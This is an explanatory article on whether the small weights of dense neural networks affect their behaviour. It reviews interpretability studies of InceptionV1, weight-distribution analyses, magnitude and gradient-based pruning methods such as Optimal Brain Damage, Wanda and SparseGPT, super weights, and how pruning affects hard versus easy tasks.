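# Do the small weights of a dense neural network matter for what it does?

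## What is the question, and what counts as a small weight?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through successive layers of simple units. A weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. Training adjusts the weights gradually until the outputs are good, so nobody chooses them by hand. A large language model has billions of weights, and in a dense network, the ordinary kind, almost none of them is exactly zero. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, sometimes read the weights directly. Nobody can read billions of numbers, so they start with the weights furthest from zero and usually stop long before they reach those closest to it.

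In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) describe ways of displaying the connections inside InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. When they had to choose which connections to look at, they generally chose those with the largest weights. The rest form a long tail of small weights, which at some point becomes impractical to inspect. They did not know how much this tail matters, but polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, made them suspect that "there could be a very important and subtle story hiding here". They saw some hope in studying sparse networks, in which most weights are exactly zero, but wrote that it was speculative whether anything learned from a sparse network would carry over to a dense one.

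A single neuron is enough to show the worry. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, an earlier article in the same series, describe how the neurons of InceptionV1 work. Each neuron takes the activations (the output values) of neurons in the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results. It then applies a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

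output = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the incoming activations, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. One neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars by combining wheels at the bottom of an image patch with windows at the top. Suppose it has a weight of 0.8 on a wheel detector, 0.6 on a window detector, and plus or minus 0.05 on each of 200 other neurons (these numbers are invented). Someone who looks only at the largest weights sees wheels and windows, which seem to explain the neuron. When every input equals 1, those two weights contribute 1.4 to the sum. If the signs of the other 200 weights are random, they partly cancel, and their total is typically about 0.7 in size (0.05 times the square root of 200). If they all had the same sign, their total would be 10 in size.

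A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a wheel or a window. Olah and colleagues treat a feature as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, though one neuron is often enough. Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several different features. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the connection amounts to 25 connections that nobody can consider individually. A small weight between such neurons could combine strong positive and negative relations that partly cancel. A network may also spread one feature thinly over many neurons, which is called superposition, and then all the weights involved in representing it could be small.

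InceptionV1's curve detectors are neurons with one clear meaning. Olah and colleagues could read an algorithm for detecting curves off their weights, but they still reported "many smaller weights we don't understand the role of".

### How much the small weights add up to

Most weight matrices have no boundary between large and small weights. A histogram of the values has one peak near zero and falls away smoothly on both sides, so researchers have to choose a cut-off. They usually rank the weights of a matrix by absolute value and call the lowest 50%, 70% or 90% small. Magnitude pruning sets these weights to zero. *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (Ding, 2026) reports that, in twelve language models, the typical size of a weight varies more than tenfold across model families and layers. Ranking within each matrix accounts for this variation,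 whereas one fixed cut-off for a whole network would remove nearly all the weights from some matrices and few from others.

Setting a neuron's small weights to zero changes its sum by the total of each removed weight times its input. If the inputs average zero, have the same typical size and are uncorrelated, the products of different inputs average zero. The mean square of the change is then proportional to the summed squares of the removed weights, and the mean square of the original sum is proportional to the summed squares of all the weights. The relative error in the neuron's sum is therefore the square root of the removed weights' share of the summed squares.

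For weights that follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that share has a simple formula. Write φ(x) for the height of the curve at x. Its slope there is −xφ(x), so integrating x²φ(x) by parts from −t to t gives

E[x²; |x| below t] = P(|x| below t) − 2tφ(t)

The left side is the part of the average square that comes from weights smaller than t in magnitude. The whole average square is 1, so this part is also their share of the summed squares. Half of all weights are smaller than t = 0.674, where φ(t) is 0.318, so the smaller half holds 0.5 − 0.429, or about 7% of the summed squares. The smallest 70% (t = 1.036) hold about 22%, and the smallest 90% (t = 1.645) about 56%. Removing each group changes the neuron's sum by the square root of its share, or about 27%, 47% and 75%.

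The 7% and 27% figures both describe the smaller half of the weights, but the case for ignoring them looks stronger with the 7% figure. At the 90% cut-off, the argument for looking only at the largest weights is much weaker, because more than half of the total lies below the cut.

Real inputs are neither uncorrelated nor equal in size. Lifar, Savkin and colleagues (2026), in *WaterSIC*, give the general form of the error. They study quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits, but their formula covers any change to a matrix, including setting entries to zero:

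D = (1/na) · tr[(W − Ŵ) Σ (W − Ŵ)ᵀ]

W is the original matrix, with *a* rows and *n* columns, Ŵ is the altered one, tr adds up the diagonal entries, and Σ holds the average product of every pair of inputs. The formula reduces to summing the squared differences between W and Ŵ only when all inputs have the same average square and the average product of any two different inputs is zero. A hundred weights of 0.01 act exactly like one weight of 1 if their inputs always have the same value. If the inputs vary independently around zero, the weights' combined effect is typically no bigger than that of one weight of 0.1.

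A large weight can also have almost no effect if its input barely varies. In Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, Lifar and colleagues found that 12 of the 2,048 inputs to one early layer vary less than a thousandth as much as the average input.

### How close real weights come to the bell curve

Si, Jiang and Shen (2025), in *Unveiling the Mystery of Weight in Large Foundation Models*, inspected nine large models for text, images or both and concluded that their weights follow a normal distribution. Their main evidence is kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. They discarded every value more than three standard deviations from the mean and obtained average kurtoses between 2.83 and 3.33. A full normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, but one trimmed this way has a kurtosis of about 2.83. Eight of the nine models therefore have somewhat heavier tails than a normal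 distribution, and only LLaVA-NeXT matches it.

Dotzel, Chen and colleagues (2024) profiled 30 networks in *Learning from Students* and also reported heavier tails. In most of the networks, Student's t-distribution fitted the weights better than the normal curve did. The t-distribution is also bell-shaped, but it has a number called the degrees of freedom that controls its tails. The lower this number is, the more of the total sits in a few extreme values. Dotzel and colleagues regard the difference from a normal curve as unimportant above about 10 degrees of freedom. The language model LLaMA2-7B averaged about 6.8 and the image network ResNet-50 about 3, while the normal curve fitted BERT and BLOOM-7B better.

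The table repeats the calculation for t-distributions with 6 and 3 degrees of freedom. Each cell gives the small weights' share of the sum of squared weights, followed by the relative error from removing them under the same assumptions about the inputs.

| Distribution of the weights | Lowest 50% | Lowest 70% | Lowest 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7%; error 27% | 22%; error 47% | 56%; error 75% |
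| Student's t, 6 degrees of freedom | 5%; error 23% | 17%; error 41% | 46%; error 68% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 3%; error 17% | 10%; error 31% | 29%; error 54% |

Reading the largest weights works better when the weight distribution has heavy tails, but at the 90% cut-off the error is above half even in the last row.

An average over a whole network also mixes matrices of different kinds. A transformer, the design behind current language models, alternates attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. In Llama-2-7B, Lifar and colleagues found that a normal distribution fit the feed-forward matrices almost perfectly, and fit the attention matrices that carry content between positions just as well. The query and key matrices, which determine where each position takes its information from,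 had heavier tails. This may partly explain why Dotzel and colleagues' average for the same model fell short of normal.

Ding found a similar division by fitting a curve to the middle 80% of magnitudes in each matrix. The fitted shape parameter is about 1.20 for normally distributed weights. Its median was between 1.186 and 1.204 for feed-forward matrices in all twelve models, but between 0.76 and 0.99 for query and key matrices in the two OLMo models. The fit leaves out the smallest tenth of the weights, so it provides no evidence about them.

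When there is a gap in weight sizes, it usually separates a few very large weights from all the rest, including others that an ordinary ranking would call large. All eight models for which Ding had layer-by-layer weights contain a few such outliers. In one layer of OLMo-1-7B, the largest weight was 107 times the 99th percentile.

Some Qwen models are an exception. Ding examined seven with 3 billion parameters or more, and all of them had a second population of small weights beside the main one in their early feed-forward layers. Of the nine matrices examined more closely, four had two distinct peaks and the others had a shoulder on the main peak. In one layer, Ding traced much of the second population to whole channels whose weights are all small. In these cases, the small weights form a real group, which can be used to set a cut-off.

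### The same function with different weights

A more basic problem with using magnitude to judge importance is that many sets of weights can compute the same function. Multiplying the sum inside a ReLU neuron by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Multiplying all of a neuron's input weights and its constant b by 100, and dividing all its output weights by 100, therefore leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. For example, a neuron with an input weight of 0.01 and an output weight of 10 computes the same function as one with an input weight of 1 and an output weight of 0.1. A search for large input weights would miss the first neuron, and a search for large output weights would miss the second.

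Rescaling changes all of a neuron's input weights by the same factor, so it can't change their order relative to each other, only how they compare with other neurons' weights in the matrix. Many training methods also penalise the summed squares of the weights. That penalty is lowest when a neuron's input and output weights are balanced, which should make extreme mismatches rarer. They do still occur. Lifar and colleagues found four neurons with abnormally large input weights in two feed-forward layers of Qwen3-8B. Setting those weights to zero raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by less than 0.01 from 9.73. A ranking by magnitude would have put these weights among the last to remove, although removing any four neurons from a model of that size would probably have little effect.

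Transformers allow a more drastic change. Their layers communicate through the residual stream, a long vector from which every layer takes its input and to which it adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, observed that this vector has no "privileged basis": one could rotate it, and rotate all the matrices that interact with it to match, without changing what the model does. For a matrix W that takes its input x from the stream, and a rotation R, the identity is

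Wx = (WRᵀ)(Rx)

If a row of W has a single weight of 1 and 4,095 zeros, a suitable rotation turns it into 4,096 weights of plus or minus 1/64. The sum of the squares is still 1. The reverse rotation turns these small weights back into one large weight and 4,095 zeros.

A transformer's normalisation layers typically rescale the residual vector to a standard length before each layer takes its input, and a rotation does not affect this rescaling. Many models also multiply each coordinate by its own learned factor, and some subtract the average of the coordinates. Both steps depend on the choice of axes, so one has to fold them into the neighbouring matrices before rotating. Engineers use such rotations because, as Lifar and colleagues explain, mixing many weights with random signs removes the outliers that make a matrix hard to store in few bits.

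The neurons inside a feed-forward layer cannot be rotated in this way, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. The neuron axis of a feed-forward matrix therefore has a meaning of its own, unlike the axis that connects to the residual stream.

A small number can also result from multiplying matrices together. Voss and colleagues often used expanded weights, the product of the weights in adjacent layers with the non-linear steps left out or replaced by linear ones. Elhage and colleagues use the term virtual weights for the corresponding products in a transformer, which connect layers directly through the residual stream. Neither is a stored parameter, and a value near zero can hide a strong influence. For example, InceptionV1 has boundary detectors that respond to a change from fine to coarse texture and also to the opposite change. Certain neurons two layers earlier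 excite such a detector in one case and inhibit it in the other. The two effects cancel in the expanded weights, leaving a value near zero.

### Three meanings of "small weights do not matter"

Saying that small weights do not matter can mean that they are removable, so the network still does its job after someone sets them to zero and perhaps adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. Pruning experiments test this directly, and they show how the altered network performs on the tested tasks.

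Saying that small weights don't matter can also mean that no output of the trained network depends on them. That is a much stronger claim, and a successful removal does not prove it. A classifier that scores an image 9 for "dog" and 2 for "cat" will still answer "dog" if removing the small weights shifts both scores by 27%. Those weights affected the scores, but a test that checks only the answer would miss it. Two groups of weights may also do the same work, in which case either can be removed but not both.

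Someone trying to understand the network wants to know whether they can explain how it computes its answers without including the small weights. Small weights could affect the output and still be left out of the explanation if they only add something like noise, which has no pattern to explain. The explanation might also need weights that can be removed without changing the test results, for instance because they implement a backup route or a skill that the test didn't require.

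Weights that do nothing can be removed and need no explanation. But weights that can be removed, or that need no explanation, may still do something. Removable weights may also have structure, and weights without structure can't always be removed.

Olah and colleagues set the weights of an artificial curve-detecting circuit by hand, following their account of how the curve detectors in InceptionV1 work. Its behaviour came close to that of the original. This is decent evidence that detecting curves does not require the small weights whose role they could not explain. But the imitation was not exact, so the result leaves open what those weights do in InceptionV1 itself. They also allowed that the original neurons might respond rarely or weakly to some other kind of image, and the unexplained small weights are an obvious candidate for the cause.

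## How much of a network still works once its small weights are removed?

Researchers use three different experiments to test whether a network can do without its small weights. In one-shot pruning, they set the small weights to zero and test the network straight away. They can also train the remaining weights further after pruning, before they test the network. In a lottery ticket experiment, they return the remaining weights to the random values they had before training and train this sparse network from the start. The name comes from Frankle and Carbin's 2019 hypothesis that a dense network contains a small subnetwork that could learn the task about as well on its own, starting from the same initial values.

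Only one-shot pruning, without further training, shows which weights the trained network was using. Suppose a neuron has weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on two inputs that always have the same value. Setting the 0.4 to zero lowers the neuron's sum by 40%. Further training can then raise the other weight from 0.6 to 1, which restores the original sum. One weight is therefore enough for the task, even though the original neuron was using both. A lottery ticket experiment shows even less about the trained network, because it discards the trained values and keeps only the choice of which weights may differ from zero.

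### Scoring a weight by the damage its removal does

Pruning by magnitude is an old idea, and so is the objection to it. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, a paper from around 1990, called deleting the smallest weights a reasonable initial strategy, but they wanted a better measure of importance. They defined a weight's saliency as the change in the training error when someone deletes that weight. Measuring this directly would mean testing the network once for every weight, so they approximated it. If each weight uᵢ changes by a small amount δuᵢ, the training error E changes by

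δE = Σᵢ gᵢδuᵢ + ½ Σᵢ hᵢᵢδuᵢ² + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ hᵢⱼδuᵢδuⱼ + higher-order terms

Here gᵢ is the slope of the error as weight i changes, and hᵢᵢ is the curvature, or how fast that slope changes. The interaction between weights i and j is hᵢⱼ, or how much changing one alters the slope for the other.

Le Cun and colleagues then made three assumptions. Training has finished at a minimum of the error, so all the slopes are zero. Weights do not interact, so the terms with two different weights disappear. The error is also close to quadratic, which makes the higher-order terms negligible. Deleting weight k means changing it by −uₖ, which leaves

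saliency of weight k = ½ hₖₖuₖ²

Ranking weights by saliency is the same as ranking them by magnitude only if they all have the same curvature. A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 400 has a saliency of 2, while a weight of 1 with a curvature of 1 has a saliency of 0.5. Saliency also avoids the rescaling problem with magnitude. Making a ReLU neuron's input weights 100 times larger and its output weights 100 times smaller divides the input weights' curvature by 10,000, so their saliency stays the same.

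Le Cun and colleagues pruned a network that recognised handwritten digits and had 2,578 adjustable parameters. They used a formula to estimate each parameter's saliency, which is how much deleting it would raise the training error. Deleting the parameters with the lowest saliency first raised the error much less than deleting the smallest first. Random deletion raised it so much that its curve would not fit on the same graph. The formula predicted the error well for about the first 800 deletions, or 30% of the parameters. It then became less accurate because interactions between parameters mattered more and the deleted weights were larger. When they retrained the network after pruning, they could delete about 60% of the parameters with almost no change in performance on training or test data.

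Removing the whole second-to-last layer of an earlier network with 10,000 parameters halved the number of parameters. The mean squared error of the outputs rose tenfold on the training examples and by 50% on new ones, yet the network misclassified fewer of the test digits. As in the dog and cat example, classification errors alone would not have revealed how much the outputs changed.

### Weights that interact

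Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, dropped the assumption that weights don't interact. In every problem they studied, the interactions were strong. A two-weight example shows why this matters for a long tail of small weights. Take the weights 0.6 and 0.4 again, give each a curvature of 1, and let the interaction between them be 0.9, as it might be if their inputs nearly always rise and fall together. Their saliencies are 0.18 and 0.08, which add up to 0.26. Deleting both actually raises the error by

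½(0.6² + 0.4² + 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.476

If the interaction were −0.9 instead, the combined harm from deleting both would be only 0.044, because the two changes would mostly cancel. So deleting thousands of small weights together could do harm even if deleting any one of them does not. Large individual effects may also partly cancel when the weights are deleted together.

Hassibi and Stork's method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, also adjusts the remaining weights each time it deletes one. If H is the matrix of all the curvatures and interactions, the cost of deleting weight q after the best possible adjustment is

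L = w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq)

where [H⁻¹]_qq is the diagonal entry for weight q in the inverse of H. With an interaction of 0.9, deleting the 0.4 weight now costs 0.015 rather than 0.08, because the other weight rises from 0.6 to 0.96 and makes up for most of the loss. Like retraining, this tests whether the network could manage without a weight. It underestimates how much the network was using that weight before.

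The Optimal Brain Surgeon paper's clearest case against pruning by magnitude was a network with nine weights that computed exclusive-or, a function whose output is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. In the trained network it illustrated, deleting the smallest weight left a network that could not solve the problem even with retraining. Optimal Brain Damage also deleted the wrong weight. Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted a different one, adjusted the others, and reached zero error. In some networks that started from other initial values, the smallest weight was a suitable one to delete. The experiment shows that a small weight can be essential, but a network this small has almost no spare weights, so the result gives little idea of how often that happens in a large network.

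Larger networks could lose most of their weights and still work. On three benchmark problems based on logical rules, Hassibi and Stork reduced networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 without changing their accuracy. They also cut a network that learned to pronounce English text from 5,546 weights to 1,560, with a round of retraining in between, and its test error fell from 5,259 to 4,701. The surviving weights changed along the way, so none of these results shows that the original networks relied on so few weights.

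### One-shot pruning of language models

A matrix of interactions for a model with seven billion weights would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers usually prune language models one layer at a time. They run some sample text through the model and try to keep each layer's outputs close to what they were. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced a method of this kind, Wanda, which gives the weight from input j to output i the score

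Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖₂

The second factor is the norm of the input, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the sample. A weight of 0.01 on an input with a norm of 50 scores 0.5. A weight of 0.1 on an input with a norm of 1 scores 0.1, so Wanda would delete the larger weight first. Inputs can differ this much. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, in models with more than about six billion parameters, a few coordinates of the internal vectors have values roughly 100 times larger than typical.

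Wanda applies Optimal Brain Damage to each neuron separately, using the error in the neuron's own sum instead of the training error. Setting one weight to zero changes that sum on each token by the weight times its input. Squaring these changes and adding them up over the sample gives Wᵢⱼ²‖Xⱼ‖₂², the square of Wanda's score. SparseGPT (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) is closer to Optimal Brain Surgeon because it accounts for interactions between inputs and adjusts the surviving weights.

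Sun and colleagues compared the methods on Meta's LLaMA and LLaMA-2 models. Each method deleted half the weights in every linear layer. Together, these layers hold about 99% of a model's parameters. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better, and average accuracy on seven tasks.

| Model | Dense | Magnitude, 50% | SparseGPT, 50% | Wanda, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 5.68; 60.0% | 17.29; 46.9% | 7.22; 54.9% | 7.26; 54.2% |
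| LLaMA-13B | 5.09; 62.6% | 20.21; 47.6% | 6.21; 58.6% | 6.15; 59.3% |
| LLaMA-30B | 4.77; 65.4% | 7.54; 53.8% | 5.31; 63.1% | 5.24; 63.6% |
| LLaMA-65B | 3.56; 67.0% | 5.90; 62.7% | 4.57; 66.3% | 4.57; 66.7% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 3.12; 67.1% | 4.98; 60.9% | 3.98; 67.3% | 3.98; 67.0% |

LLaMA-7B gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 18% (the inverse of its perplexity). Deleting the smaller half of its weights lowers that to about 6%, while deleting the half that the pruning method Wanda selects lowers it to about 14%. The model can therefore lose half its weights with moderate damage, but losing the smaller half damages it much more.

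Larger models tolerate pruning better. Pruning LLaMA-65B with Wanda lowers its average accuracy on the seven tasks by only 0.3 percentage points, and the pruned model still beats the dense LLaMA-30B. But its perplexity rises by 28%, so the removed weights did help the model predict text. Averages over tasks can also hide large differences between abilities.

### Why magnitude pruning does so badly

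Much of the damage from magnitude pruning comes from comparing weights whose inputs differ in size. When Sun and colleagues pruned LLaMA-7B by magnitude, perplexity rose to 17.29 if they ranked all the weights in a layer together, but only to 8.86 if they ranked each weight against others with the same input. Weights that share an input also share an input norm, so Wanda and magnitude rank them identically. Wanda reached its lowest perplexity, 7.26, when it ranked each weight against others that feed the same neuron.

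This suggests that anyone who reads weights directly should multiply each weight by the typical size of its input before comparing weights on different inputs. Some of the weights in the tail will then rank among the most influential. This correction cannot account for interactions, but those seem to make little difference at 50% sparsity, since SparseGPT includes them and does no better than Wanda overall. Adjusting the remaining weights after pruning LLaMA-7B with Wanda did not help either.

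That changes when fewer weights are left. Removing 70% of LLaMA-7B's weights with Wanda raised its perplexity to 84.5, and adjusting the remaining weights only brought it down to 29.65. The pattern of deletion matters too. Some graphics processors run faster if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Removing half the weights in this pattern, rather than without that restriction, raised Wanda's perplexity from 7.26 to 11.53 and that of magnitude pruning from 17.29 to 42.13. If a group of four contains three important weights, the pattern still requires removing one of them.

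Retraining recovers much of the performance lost to pruning. Sun and colleagues took the LLaMA-7B that Wanda had pruned to 50% and trained its remaining weights for up to three days on four GPUs, keeping the deleted weights at zero. Its perplexity fell from 7.26 to 5.98, not far above the dense model's 5.68, and its accuracy rose from 54.2% to 58.2%. The deleted weights look nearly dispensable when the rest can be retrained, but the one-shot test shows that a noticeable part of the original model's performance depended on them.

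Findings differ on how much of a network magnitude pruning can safely remove. According to *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026), Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) found that pretrained transformers can lose 30% to 50% of their weights without retraining before performance drops sharply. Within that range, magnitude pruning did as well as lottery ticket methods, which need much more computation. But Frantar and Alistarh found that magnitude pruning fails on large language models even when it removes a fairly small share of the weights. Removing the smaller half of LLaMA-13B's weights almost quadruples its perplexity, so 50% is clearly too much for some models.

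All the models in the table date from 2023. Developers have since trained models of similar size on far more text, which may leave fewer weights to spare, so current models might not still work after losing half their weights. Pruning methods have also developed. In *Wanda++* (2025), for example, the score for each weight also includes gradients, which measure how sensitive later results are to that weight.

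### Super weights

Deleting a single weight can damage a model far more than deleting half its weights. Yu and colleagues (2025) call such weights super weights. They found these weights by tracing unusually large activations back to their source in the matrices that write the output of feed-forward layers into the residual stream.

Subramanian and colleagues took the weights that Yu and colleagues had identified in five language models and set them to zero. Zeroing the one such weight in Mistral-7B made the model's perplexity too large to compute and cut its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, from 80.3% to 25.6%. Random guessing would score about 25%. Zeroing three weights in Llama-3-8B had the same effect. In OLMo-1B, zeroing two weights raised perplexity from 13 to almost 48,000.

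Setting two weights to zero also left OLMo-7B unable to predict text, raising its perplexity from 9.6 to about 42,000. It still answered 60.5% of the ARC-Easy questions correctly, down from 73.3%. Subramanian and colleagues explain that a model can still prefer the right answer among four fixed choices even when it generates text very badly. Multiple-choice accuracy is evidently a weak test of whether a deletion has left the rest of a model's behaviour intact.

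Changing a super weight without deleting it can be just as harmful. In *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models* (2024), multiplying one weight in LLaMA-2-13B by 10 raised the model's perplexity to about 4,363, while random changes to weights at two other positions had no noticeable effect.

Super weights are unusually large, so there is a good chance of finding them among a network's largest weights, but not every large weight is a super weight. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights in the same type of matrix in five other models, including Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B, and found almost no change. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B were about 1.2, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B. Subramanian and colleagues took the lack of change as evidence that super weights are not universal. That seems premature, because they did not search these five models for weights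 that cause large activations, which is how Yu and colleagues had found the original super weights.

The damage from removing a super weight also doesn't measure how much of the computation that weight carries out. A blown fuse can darken a whole house, though the fuse produces none of the light. Super weights show that importance is very unevenly spread when researchers delete weights one at a time, but the small weights could still be important collectively, and the pruning results for LLaMA-7B suggest that they are.

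### What a single feature needs

Perplexity and accuracy depend on everything a network does, but an interpretability researcher often wants to explain a single feature, which might need far fewer weights. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez, 2022) tested whether it does in convolutional neural networks, which include InceptionV1. These networks slide small grids of weights, called kernels, across an image. Each kernel connects one channel of a layer to one channel of the next. Hamblin and colleagues treated the output of a single channel as a feature and looked for a subnetwork that preserved this output as closely as possible. They either kept a kernel's original weights or set them all to zero, so no other weight could grow to compensate.

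They compared magnitude with three scores based on gradients. One of these, SNIP, estimates the change in a feature's activation f from deleting a weight w as −w · ∂f/∂w, and averages the size of this change over the weights in a kernel. Le Cun and colleagues dropped this slope term from their formula because training brings the overall error to a minimum, where the slope is zero. Training does not minimise the activation of any particular feature, so here the slope usually matters.

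Hamblin and colleagues tested 60 randomly chosen features in each of several networks, including AlexNet and InceptionV1, using 2,000 photographs. They measured the correlation between each feature's original activations and those of the pruned network. Pruning by any of the three gradient scores preserved the features better than pruning by magnitude. A kernel's size is a poor guide to how much a feature depends on it, because a large kernel may serve other features or may affect this one only through a tiny kernel in a later layer.

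Some features needed very few of their kernels. Hamblin and colleagues reproduced one AlexNet feature quite closely with 13 of the 12,864 kernels that lead to it, or about 0.1%. The resulting diagram was small enough to read in full and suggested that the feature mainly responds to a magenta dot on the middle right of its image patch, although its visualisation in the full network had looked much more complicated. Other features lost accuracy after far fewer kernels were removed. In a version of AlexNet trained to push groups of weights towards zero, all 896 features tested kept a correlation above 0.99 when half their kernels remained, but the correlations varied widely once only a fifth or less were left.

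A pruned feature can correlate highly with the original and still have different values. If every activation halved, the correlation would still be perfect, but the next layer would receive different inputs. The test also deletes whole kernels, so it can't show whether the small weights inside the surviving kernels matter.

The kernels a feature needs also depend on the test images. One polysemantic channel in the specially trained AlexNet responded to both terrier faces and metal cylinders with horizontal lines. Hamblin and colleagues extracted one subnetwork that preserved the channel's response to terriers but not to cylinders, and another that did the reverse. The two subnetworks shared most of the first layer's kernels but overlapped less in later layers. When Hamblin and colleagues divided the images at random instead, the resulting subnetworks were nearly the same, so the earlier separation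 came from what the images showed. Someone who tested the channel only on terriers would therefore have deleted kernels it needs for cylinders.

The same thing happened with a channel that detects circles. A subnetwork that preserved the channel's response to an arc at one angle also worked for larger and smaller arcs, but not for arcs at other angles. Subnetworks for different angles shared less than a tenth of their kernels. Other subnetworks preserved the channel's negative response to square corners, which probably helps it tell circles from squares. A test that used only circles could easily miss the connections responsible for the response to corners.

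*Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* extends this approach to the output units of image classifiers, which each represent one category. The median category needed 5% of the connections to reach 85% of the full network's score on a measure of how well the subnetwork can stand in for the original unit. With a median of 13.3% of the connections left, the score peaked at 188% of the full network's. The proposed explanation is that pathways for different categories interfere with one another, and the full network needs inhibition to limit this interference. If so, many of the deleted connections did affect the unit's output, and the high score shows that the subnetwork no longer behaves like the original.

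A network can need most of its weights even if each feature depends on only a small subnetwork, because a connection that is useless for one feature may be essential for another. If each category used a random 5% of the connections, 50 categories would together use about 92% of them. Real subnetworks are not random, and the overlap between those for different categories ranged from under 1% to over 99%, so the true total could be much lower.

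Building a feature by hand, as Olah and colleagues did for curves, shows which weights are enough to produce it without deleting any. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared hand-written curve detectors with the ones in InceptionV1 on synthetic curves and found similar responses across a range of sizes and orientations. This test did not cover textures, faces or other things in photographs. The rest of InceptionV1 learned to work with the original detectors, including any weak responses to such things, so it might classify images less well with the replacements, even though they respond similarly to curves.

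## Which abilities go first when small weights are removed?

A test score is an average, so it barely changes when a model loses a skill that few of the questions need. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and 20 of the questions need an unusual skill. If pruning destroys that skill, the model loses at most 20 correct answers, and its score falls from 80% to 78% at worst. Small gains on other questions could offset even that drop.

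Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, looked for hidden losses of this kind in image classifiers. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning on ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, and removed the smallest weights gradually during training. Removing 70% of the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.7% to 75.0%, but in 372 classes the change in accuracy differed significantly from the average change. Removing 50% affected 170 classes in this way, and removing 30% affected 68. The last figure is hardly more than chance, because a test with a 5% significance threshold should flag about 50 of 1,000 classes even if pruning does nothing.

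They also picked out the images that pruned and unpruned networks usually labelled differently. At 90% sparsity, these made up about 10% of the test images. Unpruned networks labelled only about 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of the whole test set. People who examined a sample judged that 59% of these images showed several objects, compared with 40% of the others, and that 44% required a fine distinction between similar classes, compared with 9%. Pruning seems to have changed mainly the labels that were already uncertain.

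Hooker and colleagues pruned their networks during training, so the networks could adapt to losing weights. Their results are therefore only weak evidence about what the small weights contribute in a dense network that has finished training.

### The Junk DNA Hypothesis

Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023), in *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, removed small weights from pretrained language models and varied task difficulty in six ways. They argue that the small weights hold knowledge needed for difficult tasks but not for easy ones. The name refers to DNA that does not code for proteins, which biologists once thought useless.

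| What makes the task harder | Model | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Less data for fine-tuning (further training on the task) | RoBERTa-Base | GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks |
| More answer options, from two to four | Vicuna-7B | MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects |
| A longer passage around the answer, or no passage at all | Vicuna-7B | TriviaQA, trivia questions |
| Fewer worked examples in the prompt, from five to none | Vicuna-7B | MMLU |
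| A larger gap between human and model accuracy | Vicuna-13B | PIQA, HellaSwag and OpenBookQA |
| Writing out a fact instead of choosing an option | Vicuna-7B | FreebaseQA compared with MMLU |

RoBERTa is an older model for analysing text, and the Vicuna models are chatbots built on LLaMA. For the human comparison, Yin and colleagues divided the gap by human accuracy. This gave 17.5% for PIQA, 37.6% for HellaSwag and 60.4% for OpenBookQA. They measured the damage from pruning as

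normalised performance drop = (f_p − f_d) / f_d

where f_d is the dense model's score and f_p is the pruned model's. A fall from 50% to 45% is therefore a drop of 10%.

In all six comparisons, removing small weights hurt performance more on the harder version of the task, and the damage grew steadily as more were removed. Vicuna-7B could lose the smallest 14% of its weights without any drop on MMLU when the prompt included five worked examples, but not when it included none. The pruning methods Wanda and SparseGPT also preserved performance better on easy tasks than on hard ones.

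### Difficulty or a thin margin?

Part of the pattern arises because the formula doesn't correct for guessing. Suppose a model scores 70% when there are two options and 50% when there are four, where guessing would score 50% and 25%. If pruning halves the model's advantage over guessing in both cases, its scores fall to 60% and 37.5%. The normalised drops are 14% and 25%, so pruning appears to do much more damage when there are four options.

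This can't explain the result for worked examples, because guessing scores 25% on MMLU however many examples the prompt contains. If a model scored 45% without examples and 50% with five, and lost half its advantage over guessing in each case, the formula would give drops of 22% and 25%. The easier version, with five examples, would show the larger drop, but Yin and colleagues found the opposite.

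A thin margin could still explain their finding. A model chooses the option with the highest score, and on a hard question the right option may be only just ahead. Almost any disturbance can then change the answer, as seems to have happened with Hooker and colleagues' images. Hard tasks would therefore suffer first even if the small weights held nothing special. One could test this by adding random noise to all the weights, scaled to have the same total effect on each layer's outputs as pruning, and seeing whether hard tasks again suffer first.

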